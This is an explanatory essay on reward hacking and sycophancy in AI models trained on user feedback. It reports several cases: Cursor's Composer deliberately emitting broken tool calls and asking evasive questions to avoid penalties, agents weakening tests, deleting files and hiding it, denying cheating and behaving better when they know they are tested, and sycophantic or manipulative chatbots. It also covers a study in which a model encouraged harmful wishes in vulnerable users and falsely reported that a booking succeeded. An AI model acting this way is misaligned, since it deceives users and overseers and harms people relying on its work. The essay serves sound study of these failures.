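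A simulated task also allows several attempts from the same starting point. A customer normally sees only one, and Cursor hasn't published what it compares that attempt with. It also hasn't published the reward formula, how long an edit must survive to count as kept, how many customers took part, or the margins of error. It doesn't say whether 2.28% is a relative change or a change in percentage points.

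### Broken calls

Composer sometimes writes a tool call that the harness can't execute, for example because an argument is missing. Cursor at first discarded these examples from the training data, so they could never bring a negative reward. As a result, Composer learned to write broken calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1 (these numbers are also invented). On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call scores 0.

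This can happen without the model planning it. On hard tasks, most honest attempts fail, so training makes the actions in them less probable. Training never does this to broken calls, because they aren't in the data. The probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, so as the other actions become less probable, broken calls become more probable.

Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in the training data as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, the same as a failed attempt, then a genuine attempt with any chance of success has a higher expected reward.

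### Questions instead of edits

Composer also learned to ask a clarifying question when a request was risky, because part of its reward came from its edits and it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. This fault was harder to see than the first because asking clarifying questions is often desirable.

Cursor's real scores are unknown, but as an illustration, an edit that the customer keeps could earn 1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0. A question would then have the same role as abstention in EchoSpec with λ = 1, and its expected score would be higher than an edit's whenever the customer is less than 50% likely to keep the edit.

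A question about an ambiguous request may be what the customer needs, but it scores 0 whatever it achieves. A specific question such as "Should large albums become one PDF or several?" gets the same score as a vague one such as "Could you tell me more about the export button?"

One possible fix would credit the question for the edit that follows it and subtract a penalty, say 0.3, for the customer's trouble. In the table, a useful question raises to 90% the chance that the customer keeps the edit, and a useless one doesn't change it.

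| Chance of keeping the edit now | Edit now | Any question, scored 0 | Useful question, with credit and cost | Useless question, with credit and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 40% | −0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.9 |

With the fix, asking a question is better than editing only when the question is useful and the edit is risky enough.

Under the simple scores, the agent should still edit when its chance of success is above one half. But Jackson and colleagues say that under Cursor's actual reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, because of a quirk they don't describe, and that the editing rate would have fallen steeply if left alone. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised, but they haven't published the new reward. Even with a stable editing rate, Composer could still be asking about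 the wrong requests.

The fault could have improved one of the measures in Cursor's comparison. Suppose customers make 60 easy requests and 40 risky ones, and they keep 90% of the edits on easy requests and 30% on risky ones. If Composer always edits, they keep 54 + 12 = 66 edits out of 100. If it asks questions instead of editing on the risky requests, they keep 54 out of 60. The share of edits kept rises from 66% to 90%, although customers get 12 fewer edits they wanted. Cursor doesn't say whether it calculates the share per edit or per request, or whether it made the comparison before or after the repair.

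### Which failures users notice

Jackson and colleagues admit that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model learns from live sessions, because the model can exploit any part of the system that records and scores them. But they argue that it is also "harder for the model to get away with", because real users want their work done and will object if the model cheats, whereas a simulation just gives it a higher score. Each attempted hack, they say, therefore helps developers find a flaw in the system.

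Their own examples only partly support this. Both hacks developed while real people were using the product. Evasive questions may well have annoyed customers, but that annoyance didn't affect the reward in a way that discouraged the questions. Cursor's staff discovered the problem by watching the editing rate, which wasn't part of the reward. In the simulated training of Composer 2.5, where no user could object, monitoring that was also separate from the reward found the recovered code.

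The argument also depends on what a customer can see. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a failure lowers the reward only if it becomes visible quickly. The table gives some likely outcomes.

| Failure | How the customer would find out | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|
| The program no longer starts | By running it | Undoes the edit |
| The agent asks what the request already said | By reading the question | Complains, but has no edit to reject |
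| The agent deletes a file it shouldn't have touched | By looking at the list of changes | Undoes the edit, if it's still possible |
| The export works only for the albums in the tests | By trying a different album | Keeps the edit |
| The agent weakens a test until it passes | By reading the test | Keeps the edit |
| The new code has a security hole | Perhaps months later, or never | Keeps the edit |

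In the last three rows, the agent gets the same reward as for good work, and more than it would get for an honest attempt that visibly fails. Training on customers' reactions therefore discourages obvious cheating but can favour cheating that nobody spots. This second effect may grow as the agent gets better at making its work look finished.

People's public complaints are consistent with this. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from places such as GitHub and Hacker News, sorted by a language model into overlapping categories. Agents doing more than they were asked account for 43.4%, destructive actions for 17.2%, reward hacking for 6.0% and tampering with tests for 1.2%. Nobody has verified the reports, and we can't tell from the figures whether test tampering is rare or just rarely noticed, since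 a weakened test is harder to notice than a deleted folder.

A customer who suspects that the agent cheated may not find out by asking it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

A model's explanation of its code can mislead even an expert. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming attempts by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. The model's explanations sounded so reasonable that the grader seemed wrong. On closer reading, the numbers in the explanations differed slightly from those in the code, and the difference changed what the solution did. A user who read only the explanation would keep that edit.

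Cursor checks the agent between training and release, but the check may not stop every hack. One of the evaluations it developed for Composer 2 tests whether the agent avoids editing when the user has only asked a question, so an agent that edits too little would do well on it. CursorBench should catch a severe decline in editing, since its tasks require large changes. A slow decline could pass the check several times, and with a new version every five hours, customers might receive four or five versions in a day.

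Jackson and colleagues expect customers to leave agents working for hours and then judge the complete result. They think this will give them fewer but clearer signals, which should help with failures that show up only when the whole program runs. But people are less likely to read every line of a large change, so weakened tests and special cases might become harder to find.

### How often current agents cheat

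The security company Gray Swan measures cheating without relying on customers to notice it. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The user who asked for the space would have been satisfied, but the agent had deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

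| Agent | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from Faisal. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank relative to Gemini 4 Neon is uncertain. But the difference between 4.1% and 50.9% is far too large to be noise.

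Grok 4.7 is connected to Composer through Cursor, which SpaceX finished buying in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI, had already trained an earlier model, Grok 4.5, with Cursor's help. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) attributes the new model to a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning on harder tasks, many of which take hours. These facts don't show that live training caused Grok's cheating or that Composer cheats as often. To learn how live training affects cheating, researchers would need to test the same model before and after it, on tasks where the cheating is hard for a user to see.

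Low scores also call for some caution, because an agent may behave better when it knows it is being tested. peralice put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation designed to tempt it into a shortcut, and it took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. When peralice began the instructions by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This was a quick experiment in one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't learn them in training, but an agent may still recognise that an item it has never seen is a test.

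## GPT-4o in April 2025: a reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Cursor has to infer customers' satisfaction from what they do with an edit, but ChatGPT users can report theirs directly by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that it had trained partly on those clicks. OpenAI withdrew this version within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. The incident involved ordinary replies rather than tool calls, so it shows the effect of a satisfaction reward when there is no booking or code to check.

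### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025). The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model replied that it "has potential".

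Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

### How a new signal reverses a ranking

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of the user, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It calls this an early assessment, and doesn't say how it weighted the signals or what the primary one measures. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges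 that users liked.

An invented example shows how either explanation could work. Suppose training adds the signals together, and a traveller with two separate tickets asks, "I have 40 minutes between flights. That's plenty, isn't it?" Reply A says 40 minutes is too short, because the traveller has to collect a suitcase and check in again. Reply B says it's plenty and praises the traveller's planning. A scores 0.8 on the primary signal and B scores 0.5, since B is wrong but friendly and well written. The chance of a thumbs-up is 0.3 for A and 0.9 for B.

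| Reward | Reply A: correct but unwelcome | Reply B: wrong but pleasing |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal alone | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Primary + 0.4 × thumbs-up | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Primary + 0.6 × thumbs-up | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| Primary + 0.4 × thumbs-up + another new signal that adds 0.1 to B | 0.92 | 0.96 |

B overtakes A when the weight on thumbs-up exceeds 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. The third row therefore matches the simpler diagnosis. The last row matches OpenAI's diagnosis, because neither new signal alone would reverse the ranking. The primary signal is the same in every row, but in the last two it no longer determines which reply training reinforces. OpenAI hasn't said whether its algorithm rescales rewards as GRPO does. If it does, even B's lead of 0.04 could have a large effect.

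Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a more general condition. Roughly, training makes a model agree more with users' beliefs if the replies it already gives that agree earn a higher average reward than those that don't. Raters who like agreement can create this gap. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. In the last row of the table, a penalty above 0.04 would rank A first again. But the developer needs a way to tell when the user is wrong, or the penalty will also discourage the model from reassuring a traveller who has four hours.

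### Why the checks passed

Before a release, OpenAI runs the model on fixed sets of test prompts. The results for the April update generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's replies and were more likely to come back daily.

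The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the fault because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A traveller who rewards reply B in training will probably reward it in the test too. Good results confirmed only that training had made the model more popular, as expected.

The only warning came from people whose job was to talk to the model. OpenAI says that some of them thought it "felt" slightly off, but that their hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Employees described a clearer warning to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. They said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the model was too eager to validate people, and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' ratings, and later called this "the wrong call".

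Anthropic had already developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, but a single test may not be enough. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that two such tests, SycEval and ELEPHANT, ranked the same models in opposite orders. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic on SycEval, which mainly measures agreement with factual claims, and the least on ELEPHANT.

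### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI admitted in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In a longer follow-up, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release, add a trial phase for volunteers, and let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B tests look good.

Restoring the earlier version didn't entirely remove the problem. That version dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic.

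For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests on real traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. If the same kind of grader produced both the training reward and the test scores, these figures may overstate the improvement. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot, which the release checks in May had not covered.

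The pressure to please users continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 colder, and that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees the safer model wasn't connecting with people. A memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

Other companies' models have the same weakness. Willison's *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”* quotes Anthropic's 2026 figures for conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

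### Meta's experiment with hearts

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account can't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward contributed. Meta ran a more controlled experiment, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight of "love" reactions in the reward. These are the hearts that Meta AI users can attach to replies. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so the researchers trained a separate model on a million past replies to predict how likely a reply was to get one. They used its prediction as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and then gave each version at least a million real prompts.

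| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

The chatbot became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and began to say goodbye for no reason. One user who typed gibberish several times got a farewell each time. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so past replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received a heart, and the chatbot learned to say it. Per million replies, the strongest version received about 280 extra hearts and said "bye" in about 20,800 extra replies.

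Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?" Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and a follow-up question keeps it going. Composer's reward instead encouraged questions, since asking one let the model avoid the penalty for a bad edit.

Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when a reply is already helpful enough, instead of adding the two rewards. In the flight example, if a thumbs-up counted only for replies with a primary score above 0.7, reply B would stay at 0.5 even if the traveller gave it a thumbs-up.

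### Manipulating the users who allow it

Goodbyes are harmless and easy to spot, but an earlier experiment with simulated users produced much worse behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on conversations marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

In one setting, users talked to the model as they might to a therapist. Some gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged a harmful wish, such as taking drugs, and the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sound advice. This earns more reward than treating all users alike, because encouraging everyone would displease the other 98%. The behaviour is also hard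 to detect, since the model trained with 2% of such users scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

In another setting, the agent tried to make a booking with a tool, which returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the agent mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The agent stopped lying, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

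The researchers designed the users' feedback, in some cases unrealistically, so their results show what training on exploitable ratings can do, but not how many real people give such ratings. Mixing in ordinary safety training didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the data.

### The case for using ratings

Most conversations have no reference answer. For example, there is no single correct reply to someone who asks how to tell their parents they're moving abroad. Developers can pay people to judge such replies, but Han and colleagues point out that trained raters may not share ordinary users' priorities.

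Ratings contain information about quality. OpenAI says a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". At Meta, users whose first-day share of thumbs-down was ten percentage points higher had 7% lower odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up or hearts went with 5% and 8% higher odds, respectively. These are only correlations, and returning doesn't prove that users benefited, since the sycophantic GPT-4o also brought people back.

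Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average prediction from the model that predicted hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. However, the model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores. Ratings can therefore help a developer judge tone or find replies worth investigating, but they are a weak guide to whether a reply is true.

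### Asking again later

The traveller rates reply B before reaching the airport. The 451 people on τ-bench also gave their ratings right after the conversation. A later rating could reflect the missed connection, and collecting later ratings is one way to interpret OpenAI's promise about long-term satisfaction.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tested this with a browser extension that asked people to rate a chatbot conversation, then asked again when a related email arrived. Eight participants rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed.

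The evidence is weak. Most of the recorded conversations were about homework, and the email may not have resulted from the chatbot's advice. Trust was the only one of five ratings that changed by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.045). If the ratings were independent and none had really changed, at least one would still pass the 0.05 threshold about 23% of the time. The surveys also made one participant more suspicious of the chatbot's praise.

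*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The ratings covered whole conversations and there was no second rating, so the data can't show how users would have rated a more careful reply.

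In a small number of conversations, the user had already acted on Claude's help. Some had sent personal messages Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Conversations like these got a much lower share of thumbs-up than average. But where users had adopted false beliefs, the share was still above average. Most of these users showed no regret and still believed what Claude had told them, so asking them again later might not have changed their ratings.
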